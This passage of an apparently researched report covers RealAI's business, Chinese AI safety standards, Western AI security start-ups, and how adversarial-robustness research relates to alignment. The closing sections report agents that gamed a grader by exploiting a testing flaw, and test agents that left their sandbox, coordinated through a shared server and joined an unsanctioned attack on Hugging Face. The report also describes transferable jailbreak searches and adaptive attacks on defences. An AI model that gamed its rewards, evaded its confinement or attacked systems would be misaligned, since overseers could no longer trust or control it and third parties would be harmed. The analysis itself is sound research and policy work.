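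RealAI said it would spend the money mainly on developing secure and trustworthy large-model systems and deploying them in industry. It hopes to open a new market by getting large models into companies' most important operations. Ke (2026), in *AI安全技术公司瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资*, gives the same details in almost the same words for another Chinese business outlet, so the two reports probably draw on one company announcement and do not independently confirm the details.

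The two rounds raised a total of 数亿元 ("several hundred million yuan"), according to the announcement. Taken literally, that means between 200 million and 900 million yuan, or roughly 30 to 130 million US dollars at seven yuan to the dollar. The announcement does not include the amount raised in each round, the share of the company the investors received, or the valuation. Craft lists a valuation of 2 billion yuan, dated 9 July 2021. Even if that figure was right at the time, it is now five years old, and RealAI has had at least three funding rounds since. RealAI's revenue and profit are not public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether its sales cover its expenses or it depends on investors' money.

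A Beijing government fund invested in RealAI in 2024 and a state-owned group did so in 2026, which fits the company's focus on public customers. These investments are little evidence of the products' quality, since the investors may have expected demand for secure AI to grow or wanted China to have a domestic supplier.

### Why testing alone was hard to sell

RealAI moved from testing other people's classifiers to selling large-model systems with built-in security. It had never depended on robustness testing alone. Besides RealSecure, Craft lists products for financial risk control and managing industrial equipment, both ordinary uses of machine learning.

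The group's own research suggests several reasons why few customers would pay much for a robustness test. Fixing a weakness that the test finds is expensive. Adversarial training, the most reliable remedy for image classifiers, is slow and makes the model less accurate for honest users. A company that learns its face scanner is vulnerable may reasonably do nothing, especially if criminals have easier methods, such as holding up a printed photograph. Customers with their own engineers could also run ARES or another library for free.

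Language models changed the situation because their failures are easy to see. People don't need technical knowledge to notice that a chatbot has invented a regulation or insulted a customer, and they blame the organisation that runs it. A guardrail is also easier to buy than adversarial training because it doesn't require changing the model, and it continues to work and earn fees after testing ends. Tian made a version of this argument to TMTPost in 2024, saying that large models had very few typical uses in serious settings because of safety concerns, and that nobody would trust them there until someone solved the problem. He had an interest in saying so, but RealAI's investors were hearing the same argument two years later.

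A less flattering explanation is that from 2023 investors and public bodies in China wanted large models, and a company that offered them could raise money more easily than one that offered tests. Both explanations are probably partly true. RealAI has not published revenue figures for each product, which would show how much its testing has earned.

RealAI also still tests AI systems. Its red-team models test chatbots in roughly the way RealSafe tested image classifiers. But RealAI now sells attack testing, guardrails and sometimes the model being protected, so it has a reason to find problems in other companies' models and less reason to look hard for them in its own. A customer who wants to know whether a RealAI system is secure would do better to have someone else test it.

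## 2019–2026: Tsinghua-linked firms in Chinese AI security testing and standards

RealAI sells tools for testing and protecting AI systems and helps write standards for them. RealAI and Tsinghua University are both listed among the drafters of two Chinese national standards, one on machine-learning algorithms (2023) and one on generative AI services (2025). The 2025 standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 kinds of risky content. Under it, providers are also to guard against adversarial attacks, but its requirements set no minimum level of robustness under attack.

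### Who writes the standards

The main standards body is TC260, the cybersecurity committee of the Standardization Administration of China. According to SESEC's *Landscape of AI Security Standards in China* (2025), a European overview, TC260 is building a system of standards to reduce major AI risks and support regulations such as China's interim measures on generative AI. In an undated count, SESEC lists 12 published recommended national standards on AI security and six more in preparation, along with one mandatory standard. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs the committee's secretariat, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*.

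Other bodies, including industry associations, also write standards. TC28, a committee for information technology, produced a standard on evaluating deep-learning algorithms. The industry ministry (MIIT), the Communist Party's cyberspace office and other bodies issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which set out how the country should develop its AI standards.

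Jia Kai, a policy scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wrote in a briefing for a Tsinghua policy centre that the effect of TC260's February 2024 technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, would depend on how regulators, developers and outside assessors used it. TC260 later developed the document into the 2025 standard. Recommended standards are voluntary, but this one is harder to ignore than that suggests because its stated uses include the filing and registration of services that can influence public opinion.

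#### How a company gets on the list

The process is easiest to follow in association standards because their drafting notes are public. In August 2024 a research institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group proposed a standard on algorithm security to the Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association (四川省网络空间安全协会, 2025). The association's experts approved the project that December and set up a working group. The institute and three partners had a draft by March 2025, experts reviewed it in April, and the association published the final version in November.

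A company can therefore become a drafter by proposing a standard or by joining someone else's project, which may have many participants. For example, the video company Kuaishou led work on a guideline on generative AI and intellectual property, which a standards centre organised and a trade association's committee approved. Its 39 listed drafting organisations include several law firms and a maker of household appliances. Being listed shows that a company took part, but not that it wrote anything important.

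TC260's prefaces are less informative. They list the organisations and the main individual drafters, but don't show how TC260 chose them, which organisation each person came from, or who wrote which clause.

### Where RealAI and Tsinghua appear

RealAI's earliest documented role was in the 2020 AI security framework by Wei and colleagues, who list it first among the participating organisations. Yinpeng Dong was in the writing group, probably through RealAI, since Tsinghua was not a participant. The group also included a Xiao Zihao (萧子豪), presumably the RealAI co-author of the Tsinghua group's 2019 robustness benchmark. The framework offered guidance to companies but was not a standard.

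The company and the university were more prominent in TC260's *Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (2021), a draft that included procedures for assessing how vulnerable an algorithm is to attack. Tsinghua was second on the list of drafting organisations and RealAI third. The individual drafters included Dong and a Su Hang, almost certainly the Tsinghua researcher Hang Su. The final version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023), took effect in March 2024 and lists Su but not Dong among its drafters.

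The Standardization Administration of China's generative AI standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect that November. Its 41 drafting organisations include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

By contrast, neither Tsinghua nor RealAI appears on the list for TC28's standard, *Deep learning algorithms evaluation* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), or in the Sichuan association's drafting notes, although both documents deal with adversarial examples or attacks.

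| Document | Tsinghua's place | RealAI's place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm security, 2021 draft | 2nd of 18 | 3rd of 18 |
| Algorithm security, 2023 final version | 3rd of 34 | 6th of 34 |
| Generative AI services, 2025 | 23rd of 41 | 29th of 41 |
| Deep-learning evaluation, 2025 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Sichuan algorithm security, 2025 | Not listed | Not listed |

If the organisations are listed by contribution, which the prefaces don't confirm, the two had much more influence on the algorithm standard than on the generative AI one. That would fit their expertise. Tsinghua also had a role in TC260's wider planning, as one of the organisations that wrote its 2023 white paper on AI security standards, *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）*.

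ModelBest, a language-model company with roots at Tsinghua, appears just ahead of RealAI on the generative AI list. It is not a security firm, so RealAI remains the clearest case of a Tsinghua-linked security company with a documented role.

### What the standards require

The algorithm standard covers both the technology and the services built on it. Assessors prepare, write a plan, carry out the tests, reach a conclusion and report. Two robustness researchers were among the standard's initial drafters, but about half of its pages are binding appendices on a different subject, recommendation services, which choose what users see or how a platform assigns work.

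The Sichuan drafters later aligned their text with it and included a chapter on methods for testing adversarial attacks.

The generative AI standard is more concrete. It sorts the 31 risks into five groups: content that violates "socialist core values" (8 risks), discrimination (9), commercial violations (5), violations of other people's rights (7), and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine (2). An appendix describes three sets of questions for testing a model:

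| Question bank | Minimum size | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The 17 risks in the first two groups |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Topics such as China's political system, history, gender and health |

The first bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. Providers are supposed to update all three banks every month. The third bank is a sensible addition, because a model could otherwise do well by refusing every question. The 7-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 might do poorly on it, since it refused most harmless prompts in one test.

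A model meets the main requirement for generated content if at least 90% of its sampled output contains none of the 31 risks. This share, called the "qualified rate", is measured on the model's direct output, before filtering or any other processing.

Two other clauses, neither of which sets a pass mark, are closer to the Tsinghua group's research. They require providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and to monitor inputs continuously to prevent malicious attacks, including adversarial ones.

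### From a perturbation budget to a test question

Robust accuracy should count an image only if the classifier is right about every altered version within the budget. For a language model M and N test questions q_i, the generative AI standard instead asks for

$$\text{qualified rate} = \frac{\#\{i : M(q_i) \text{ contains none of the 31 risks}\}}{N} \ge 0.9$$

This formula has no equivalent of "every altered version", so it leaves out the attacker. The questions in a question bank are written in advance, so the qualified rate measures how a model behaves when nobody is adapting to its answers. A fixed set of questions would not have exposed the weakness in the unnatural-text filter that the Tsinghua group broke in 2025.

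The budget has disappeared too, partly because a limit on pixel changes doesn't carry over to text. But budgets can become vague even where they would make sense. The deep-learning standard defines adversarial examples as inputs with "slight" interference that are likely to cause a wrong output, without quantifying "slight". Its advice on thresholds is in an appendix for information only. Two laboratories could therefore test the same classifier at budgets of 4 and 8 and reach different verdicts.

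The qualified rate is also an average, so it can hide a serious weakness. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on terrorism, and a model answers all 50 unsafely but handles the rest perfectly, its qualified rate is 97.5%, well above the pass mark. The 2017 competition had the same problem because it ranked defences by average score.

A third loss is the test's independence. For training, the standard suggests building a bank of questions that cause risky output, using it to improve the model, and then testing the model again. This is a reasonable way to fix known problems, but if the final assessment reuses those questions, a high score may only show that the model has learned them. Monthly updates reduce this risk if the new questions are really different.

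The standard does add a pass mark, which the research lacked. ARES and RobustBench rank models, but neither sets a minimum score for products that people use. Regulators need one, along with a test that many companies can run without experts in adversarial attacks. A custom attack on every model would reveal more, but it would be slow, and the result would depend on the attacker's skill. The best compromise would probably be to test every model with the fixed questions and have specialists also attack the most widely used ones for a limited time.

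In 2023, the China Federation of Electronics and Information Industry (中国电子信息行业联合会) published an industry standard that is closer to the research. It specifies how to test the robustness of systems that screen images for forbidden content, and it sorts the test samples into grades. The grades can show where a system begins to fail, somewhat as an accuracy–budget curve does.

### When one company writes the test and sells the remedy

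Several clauses of the generative AI standard create demand for what RealAI sells. Providers have to look for backdoors, which RealAI's RealSafe platform was already doing by 2021. They also have to detect harmful user inputs with keywords, classification models or other means, which is one function of a guardrail. The standards work may also help RealAI attract investors and customers, since Notrice called the company a "creator and practitioner of security standards" in a report on its 2024 funding.

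RealAI already has a conflict of interest because it tests AI systems and also sells remedies and models. Helping to write the standards adds to this conflict, since a drafter can favour requirements that match its own products. This can happen without dishonesty, because people who have spent years on one kind of attack will naturally think it is important and are likely to propose tests they already know how to run.

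There is no evidence that RealAI shaped the generative AI standard to its advantage, and doing so would have been difficult. The other drafters include the security companies Qihoo, Sangfor and Topsec, which have no reason to favour a competitor, and model developers that would have to pay for any unnecessary test. The direct-output rule also disadvantages companies that sell filters.

The developers' own conflict of interest may be more serious. Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and several others helped write the test their own models have to pass, and they benefit if it is easy. A security company usually gains from a demanding test, so including one could be a useful counterweight. RealAI is a less reliable counterweight than a company that only does testing would be, because it also sells large models.

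Companies elsewhere have similar conflicts. The Chinese financial technology company Ant Group develops language models, and Feng reports in *China's Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia* that Ant employees wrote an international guideline on testing the security of such models, and that researchers from Nvidia and other companies wrote a companion standard for generative AI applications.

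The main argument for including such companies is that few people have the skill to attack AI systems. Image defences repeatedly passed their designers' own tests and then failed against outside experts. A committee without any attackers might well list old, weak attacks and call a model secure for surviving them. The argument is good in principle, but the generative AI standard is weak evidence for it. Its drafters included an organisation whose researchers had shown how misleading non-adaptive tests can be, yet the standard doesn't require an adaptive test.

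### What safeguards exist

The public can comment on drafts, and the consultation on the algorithm standard ran from 4 August to 2 October 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Security specifications and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms*. TC260 asked commenters to disclose relevant patents, which matters because a company could profit from a standard that requires a technique it owns. The prefaces to the final standards only warn that patents may be involved and disclaim responsibility for identifying them, without describing the drafters' commercial interests.

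Publication is another safeguard, since outsiders can criticise a test only if they can read it. The generative AI standard went online two months after the authorities issued it. But it refers providers to a companion standard on data labelling, and CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, reports in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* that it had not seen a public copy of the companion standard's final text. In a note to its translation of the generative AI standard, CSET also wrote that it was unclear how far China could enforce the stricter measures given the fierce competition among its AI companies.

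The most useful missing safeguard would be a rule that stops companies from assessing models they trained or sold. The generative AI standard already has a similar rule for data labelling, where the person who reviews a task can't be the person who did it, but its clauses on model safety have no such rule for assessors.

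## 2018–2026: RealAI compared with Western AI security start-ups

RealAI started by testing classifiers and now also sells protection for language models. Two American companies, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, made the same change. Robust Intelligence grew out of Harvard University, and Cisco bought it in 2024 for a reported $400 million. HiddenLayer, whose three founders came from the antivirus industry, is still independent. Gray Swan AI is also independent. It came out of Carnegie Mellon University, and its founders, like the Tsinghua group, did research on adversarial machine learning. Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer both had modest sales for years, which suggests that few customers would pay much for expertise in fooling classifiers.

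| | RealAI | Robust Intelligence | HiddenLayer | Gray Swan AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Tsinghua University, 2018 | Harvard University, 2019 | Antivirus industry, 2022 | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Early products | RealSafe, a testing platform | Model testing and an "AI firewall" | Monitoring of models in use | By 2026: a guardrail, an automated attacker and a public attack competition |
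| Threat | Adversarial examples, backdoors | Model errors, both accidental and malicious | Evasion, poisoned training data, model theft | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaked data |
| Buyers | Ministries, state-owned companies, banks | Expedia, JPMorgan Chase, PayPal, US government | Banks, insurers, technology companies, US defence and intelligence | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and other businesses |
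| Funding | Several hundred million yuan in 2026, plus earlier rounds | $44 million | $156 million | $40 million in 2026, plus earlier funding |
| Late 2026 | Independent | Part of Cisco | Independent | Independent |

### Robust Intelligence: from Harvard to Cisco

As a doctoral student, Yaron Singer noticed that many algorithms treat a model's predictions as facts. A route planner, for example, predicts how long each street will take and then looks for the fastest route as if the predictions were exact. Singer became a professor at Harvard, and in 2019 he and Kojin Oshiba, a student from one of his seminars, started a company to find and block such errors. (One Calcalist report gives 2021 as the founding year, but the company made its first sale in 2020.)

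Robust Intelligence's product was hard to sell, according to *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, which Warner wrote for Sequoia Capital, the company's largest investor. JPMorgan Chase turned down a pilot in late 2019 because one of its engineers saw no need for it. The travel company Expedia agreed to buy the product in September 2020, when Robust Intelligence had only a mock-up. Expedia's vice-president of data science wanted the software perhaps even more for quality assurance than for security, because many of his researchers had little coding expertise. A year and a half after Robust Intelligence started, Expedia was still its only customer, and seven of its twelve employees left.

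Global Venturing's *Robust Intelligence grasps $14m* reported that Robust Intelligence had ten clients when it announced its first two funding rounds. This is hard to reconcile with Warner's account unless the ten included trial clients.

Sales then improved. Robust Intelligence raised another $30 million in December 2021, and PayPal was using the company's main product, the Robust Intelligence Model Engine, to find and fix problems in neural networks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tiger Global leads $30M round for AI reliability startup Robust Intelligence* (2021). Chase, Deloitte, Intuit and the US government also became customers.

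In January 2023 a consulting company was about to sign a contract with Robust Intelligence worth at least a million dollars. The client's chief executive then came back from the World Economic Forum, where everyone had been talking about language models, and doubted that the product was still relevant. Soon all of Robust Intelligence's customers had put their plans on hold because they no longer wanted to spend money on older kinds of AI. Singer had Oshiba lead two engineers in building a firewall for language models within six weeks, and within six months the whole company was working on guardrails.

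The first paying customer for the new product was a large American company. A trial found serious weaknesses in its system and led to the discovery that fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a company's own data, could expose the model to new security risks. A model that was safe when the customer obtained it might therefore need testing again.

Cisco invested $5 million in Robust Intelligence about a year before buying the company. It did not disclose the purchase price. Calcalist's *Inside Yaron Singer's surprising $400M sale to Cisco* takes the $400 million figure from American press reports, and Warner gives the same figure, which Sequoia was in a position to know. At that price, Cisco paid about 40 times Robust Intelligence's annual revenue of roughly $10 million. The company had 70 employees. The deal closed on 24 September 2024, according to Cisco's *Fortifying the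 future of security for AI* (2024).

The technology became the core of AI Defense, a product Cisco launched in January 2025. Some of the staff formed a research team called Foundation AI. In February 2026 Cisco expanded AI Defense with tests that adapt their attacks over several turns of conversation, and with guardrails for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. It released a self-service edition for developers in March.

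### HiddenLayer: from antivirus software to AI agents

HiddenLayer's founders, Chris Sestito, Tanner Burns and James Ballard, had worked at Cylance, which used a neural network to recognise malicious software. In 2019 attackers found weaknesses in Cylance's model that let them make malicious files it accepted as safe. VentureBeat's *HiddenLayer raises $50M to bolster defenses of enterprise AI models* quotes the founders' claim that such files could have infected every Cylance customer. The attack worked like an adversarial image, except that the altered file had to keep working as a program rather than look the same to a person.

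HiddenLayer launched publicly in 2022 with $6 million in funding and a product it called "machine learning detection and response", according to SecurityWeek's *Startup raises $6M to develop machine learning detection and response (MLDR) platform*. The name comes from a common type of security software that monitors computers for signs of an intrusion. HiddenLayer's product monitored models in the same way, without needing access to their weights or the customer's data. Microsoft's venture fund co-led a $50 million round in 2023.

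In September 2026 HiddenLayer (2026) announced a further $100 million in funding. It said its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, had grown more than tenfold in a year and it had signed more than 50 new platform customers. It did not disclose the revenue figure, but the Chinese financial site 中财网 puts it in the tens of millions of dollars (*AI安全市场爆发式增长 HiddenLayer获1亿美元融资*, 2026). If both statements are right, recurring revenue was below $10 million a year earlier, two years after the $50 million round.

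Some of the new money will pay for products that protect coding agents, which write and release software with little human oversight. HiddenLayer also looks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email.

### Gray Swan: the closest match in origin

Gray Swan's founders, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, spent over a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack. Kolter also co-wrote the 2020 paper by Rice and colleagues on overfitting in adversarial training, a problem the Tsinghua group was working on then too.

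Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026. A company announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), describes three connected products. Arena is an ongoing competition in which more than 15,000 people attack AI models. Gray Swan uses records of over a million such attacks to train the models behind Shade, which attacks a customer's system automatically, and Cygnal, a guardrail that blocks dangerous behaviour according to rules the customer sets.

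Automated platforms such as RealSafe are limited to known attacks, but Arena gives people a reason to invent new ones. The 2017 NIPS competition also did this, but it ended after one final round. Arena continues to collect attacks.

### Testing before release, or monitoring in use

RealAI and Robust Intelligence began mainly with testing, while HiddenLayer began with monitoring. A test can find a weakness before anyone exploits it, but the result may no longer hold after the model's next update. Monitoring has the same commercial advantages as a guardrail and is easy to sell as a subscription.

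Monitoring also catches different attacks. The Tsinghua group's 2019 attack on face recognition sent thousands of similar queries to one service, a pattern a monitor could detect even if each picture looked harmless. A monitor has much less evidence of a transfer attack, because the real target may receive only one picture.

The contrast was never complete and has now almost disappeared. Robust Intelligence sold a firewall early on, and HiddenLayer offered red-teaming by consultants in 2023. HiddenLayer now checks models for tampering before release, tests them with attacks and monitors them in use, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026). Cisco, Gray Swan and RealAI also sell both attack testing and guardrails.

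### Who pays

RealAI describes its customers as ministries, state-owned companies and banks, while the American companies sell mainly to private businesses. Their markets overlap, however. Robust Intelligence targeted Chase as a customer early on. Financial services is one of HiddenLayer's two largest markets, and the company says it also has customers in American defence and intelligence.

Official recognition proves little about sales in either the United States or China. In June 2026 HiddenLayer announced that it had become "Awardable" in a Department of Defense marketplace. This means that officials had assessed its pitch and that defence buyers may award it contracts, but not that any have done so.

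RealAI and the American companies differ more in why their customers buy. Under Chinese standards, providers of generative AI should look for backdoors and watch for malicious inputs, so a RealAI customer may be buying partly to satisfy a regulator. The American companies have had to persuade individual managers that the risk is real. At Expedia, that manager ran data science, not security. HiddenLayer's investors now talk about chief information security officers, who already have computer security budgets and are used to paying for protection against attacks that may never come.

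The Western start-ups' customer counts are also a reason for caution about RealAI's. Gray Swan claims just over 20 customers, and HiddenLayer considered about 50 new customers a very good year. RealAI already claimed over 300 in April 2024. It sells a wider range of products, but it probably also counts smaller sales.

### Staying independent or selling

Singer told Calcalist that Robust Intelligence could have become a billion-dollar company, but it would have taken more than four years. He had three other offers, and he thought the product would reach far more users inside Cisco's systems than after another funding round. HiddenLayer's low revenue in 2025 suggests he was right that the market was still undeveloped.

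Demand has since grown quickly. According to 中财网, the research firm Gartner expects businesses to spend $2.83 billion on AI security tools in 2026, 83% more than in 2025, and nearly $4.78 billion in 2027. Larger companies have been buying their way in:

- F5, which sells products for delivering and protecting applications, agreed in 2025 to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, according to Paladin Capital Group's *Paladin led the Series A and follow-on financings for CalypsoAI*. CalypsoAI attacks and protects generative AI systems.
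- OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, which tests AI systems during development. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Round-Up* (2026) repeats Promptfoo's claim that a quarter of the Fortune 500 use its tools.
- The software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI in August 2026 for its security and compliance tools, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reports.
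- The security company CrowdStrike said in November 2026 that it would buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, writes that they will add monitoring of agents, testing before release and emergency shutdown to its platform.

Cisco also bought Astrix Security in 2026 for about $400 million, according to Calcalist's *Cisco acquires AI security startup Astrix for $400 million*. Astrix works on a related problem, the digital identities of AI agents.

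Independent companies can still raise money. HiddenLayer and Gray Swan have done so, and Mindgard, a spin-out from Lancaster University in England, has raised $30 million, according to the university's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company*. But a large security vendor can add AI protection to existing customers' contracts, while a start-up has to win each customer separately. RealAI faces the same problem, though its state-linked investors may help it reach public buyers.

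A sale can also create a conflict of interest like RealAI's. If OpenAI completes its purchase of Promptfoo, businesses that use Promptfoo to test OpenAI's models will be relying on a tool that OpenAI owns.

### What the original expertise was worth

Robust Intelligence provides the best evidence, because it tried to sell protection for classifiers for more than two years before language models became popular. It found customers, including some large ones, but the first cared at least as much about ordinary mistakes as about attacks, and the rest stopped spending as soon as something more urgent came up. HiddenLayer could cite a real attack and had raised $56 million, but its recurring revenue was still below $10 million in 2025.

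The people and their habit of looking for ways to break a system kept their value. Robust Intelligence needed only a few weeks to build its first language-model product, and Cisco paid many times what the company's sales could justify. Some of the old techniques are also still useful. Cisco's researchers, for example, have adapted the Tsinghua group's attack on Bard for their own tests. RealAI's turn towards language models therefore looks normal for a company of this kind, and it is weak evidence about the quality of its earlier work.

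### Do the products withstand adaptive attacks?

A convincing test would let outsiders attack a guardrail and the model behind it together, knowing how both work. It would measure how many harmful requests got through and how many harmless ones the guardrail blocked. Neither HiddenLayer's nor Gray Swan's 2026 funding announcement includes results from such a test, though customers may have run them privately.

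HiddenLayer's announcement lists 39 patents and work with standards bodies, which show activity and expertise but not how well the product works. Link writes that Cygnal is faster and more accurate than other products, but gives no figures and names no competitor.

Some outside evidence supports Gray Swan's skill at attacking models. Link counts 11 recent system cards (developers' reports on a new model's abilities and risks) that cite the company's evaluations. This is better evidence than a customer count because developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI can judge the quality of attacks on their own models. However, a company's skill at breaking models does not show that its own guardrail will withstand attack. The Tsinghua group, for example, won both attack tracks in 2017, but its own defences failed soon afterwards.

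Even if every company published results, buyers would struggle to compare them. The investment firm Madrona, explaining why it backed Gray Swan in *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, writes that the industry has no baseline for protecting AI agents in use and no common way to red-team them. Image classifiers had RobustBench, which at least ran the same attacks on every model it ranked.

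## Does expertise in adversarial robustness help to align frontier models?

Kurakin and colleagues, who organised the 2017 competition, expected robustness research to matter for AI safety because attackers could use flaws like adversarial examples to take control of increasingly powerful AI systems. That argument has held up well for outside attacks. It applies less to alignment in the wider sense of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intended, because a model can go wrong without being attacked. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's test agents attacked another company's systems, though no person had told them to.

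Robustness expertise consists of methods for computing attacks, standards for testing defences, training against worst-case inputs, and people who can do all three. Some of these have carried over to aligning frontier models more than others.

### Attack methods

In 2023 researchers in the United States showed that a method from image research could work on chatbots. Their paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, describes an automatic search, partly guided by gradients, for text that makes a model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. They ran the search on two open models together, and the resulting text also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose weights are secret. TSAIL had used the same idea in 2017, when it computed images on eight classifiers to fool unknown ones.

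Research on image classifiers led directly to an attack on chatbots. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Matt Fredrikson had found weaknesses in image classifiers in 2020, and he, Zico Kolter, Andy Zou and Zifan Wang used similar methods on Meta's open chatbot. Wang then tried the attack on ChatGPT, and the team was surprised that it worked. Fredrikson, Kolter and Zou also founded Gray Swan.

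However, gradients are far less efficient on text than on images. The 2023 search takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries, to find about 20 tokens, while TSAIL's winning image attack needed ten steps. *Position* describes such searches as close to random and points out that the best attacks on language models often come from human experts, whereas simple algorithms easily beat people at attacking image classifiers. The group's particular skill, using gradients to make attacks that transfer better between models, is therefore much less useful for language models, though the idea of practising on open models and then attacking closed ones is still useful.

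### Testing defences

The testing standards developed for image defences have transferred best to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Two defences that rely on careful wording of the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's standard attacks, but each let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. The contestants succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks had succeeded in none.

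Nasr and colleagues say that language-model defences are now tested worse than image defences were a decade ago. Most designers reuse a list of old attacks or run a general-purpose attack unchanged. Carlini and Florian Tramèr, two of the main contributors, had made the same criticism of image defences in 2020, when they broke three of the Tsinghua group's defences, and they didn't need a new theory to apply it to language models.

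The study's figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because they come from different benchmarks. The researchers also used plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. A defence that takes several days of computing to break may still deter some criminals. Nasr and colleagues reply that nobody should call a system secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can break it in 24 hours.

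### When training exploits the grader

Robustness may also matter when there is no human attacker, because developers use models to judge other models. In reinforcement learning, training makes a model more likely to give answers that a grader scores highly. The grader is often a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Developers also use monitors, which flag possible problems in a model's actions or written reasoning. Reward models and monitors are classifiers or similar to them, so one would expect them to have adversarial examples too.

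Write π_θ for the model in training, x for a task, a for an answer and r̂ for the grader's score. Training looks for

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[\hat{r}(x,a)\right], \qquad \hat{r}(x,a) = r(x,a) + e(x,a)$$

where r is the score the answer deserves and e is the grader's error. An attacker searches in much the same way for the image that most increases a classifier's loss, but here there is no perturbation budget. The score can rise because the answers improve or because the model finds answers that the grader overrates. If a task is impossible, only the second way is left.

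A grader that wrongly passes one bad answer in 1,000 would look excellent in an ordinary test. But if the model produces 100,000 bad answers during training, about 100 of them will pass, and training will reinforce each one.

This problem is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program from about a decade ago that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing. In a recent case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software package. The agent found an unknown flaw in the testing interface, used it to copy the original package, and received a high reward.

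The second case also shows a limit of the comparison with images. The agent exploited ordinary software, so even a grader with perfect resistance to adversarial examples would have rewarded the copied package. Robust reward models would help with only part of the problem, and there is little evidence so far that methods from image research produce them.

### Why text is harder than images

Carlini and Tramèr are also sceptical. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), they and their co-authors Rando and Zhang argued that the move to language models had left the field with vaguer and more difficult problems. In the blunter title of the 2026 version, *Position*, they claim that the field is not making any progress.

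Part of the argument concerns the perturbation budget, which limits how much an attacker can change an input. Images need a budget because the right answer depends on the input, and replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog changes the right answer instead of fooling the classifier. Instructions for a weapon are unwanted whatever the user types, so any text is a potential attack and there is no natural limit to set. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model, which would have been pointless with an image classifier because the attacker could train it to be inaccurate.

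Harm also has no clear label, so researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. That judge makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. It also overrates defences that resemble it. If a filter misses the same kinds of harmful answer as the judge, those answers get through uncounted and the defence gets a nearly perfect score.

Image robustness is still unsolved after a decade of work, even though it has clear labels, useful gradients and a set limit on how much an attacker can change an image. *Position* concludes that if researchers can't make progress on a small, precise problem, they have little hope with a large, vague one. It recommends studying precise sub-problems, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* makes a similar recommendation in its title.

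*Position* also considers the reply that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks. An image classifier must recognise guacamole while never mistaking a cat for it, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers. But an attacker can split a harmful request into several harmless-looking questions, so it is hard to define what the chatbot must avoid or to check that it always avoids it.

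These are good reasons to doubt that robustness researchers have a solution ready for language models, but weaker evidence that their knowledge is useless. The same researchers correctly expected most of the 12 defences to fail and knew how to show it.

### Failures that need no attacker

A more serious objection is that many alignment failures don't involve a hostile input. A model may learn a goal that fits its training but not its later use (goal misgeneralisation). It may also deceive its users, or detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently.

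Image research offers a distant parallel. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that models which outperform people at a task can still fail after changes to the input that would not fool a person, which suggests that they make decisions in a fundamentally different way from people. A model can therefore do well on tests for the wrong reasons. But changing pixels reveals little about the goals of an agent that works for days on its own.

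The July 2026 incident is the best-documented example of such a failure. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and some tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

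On 8 July one agent left a request for help on a server that the agents used to install software, and other agents found it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that had used the server as a message board by 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

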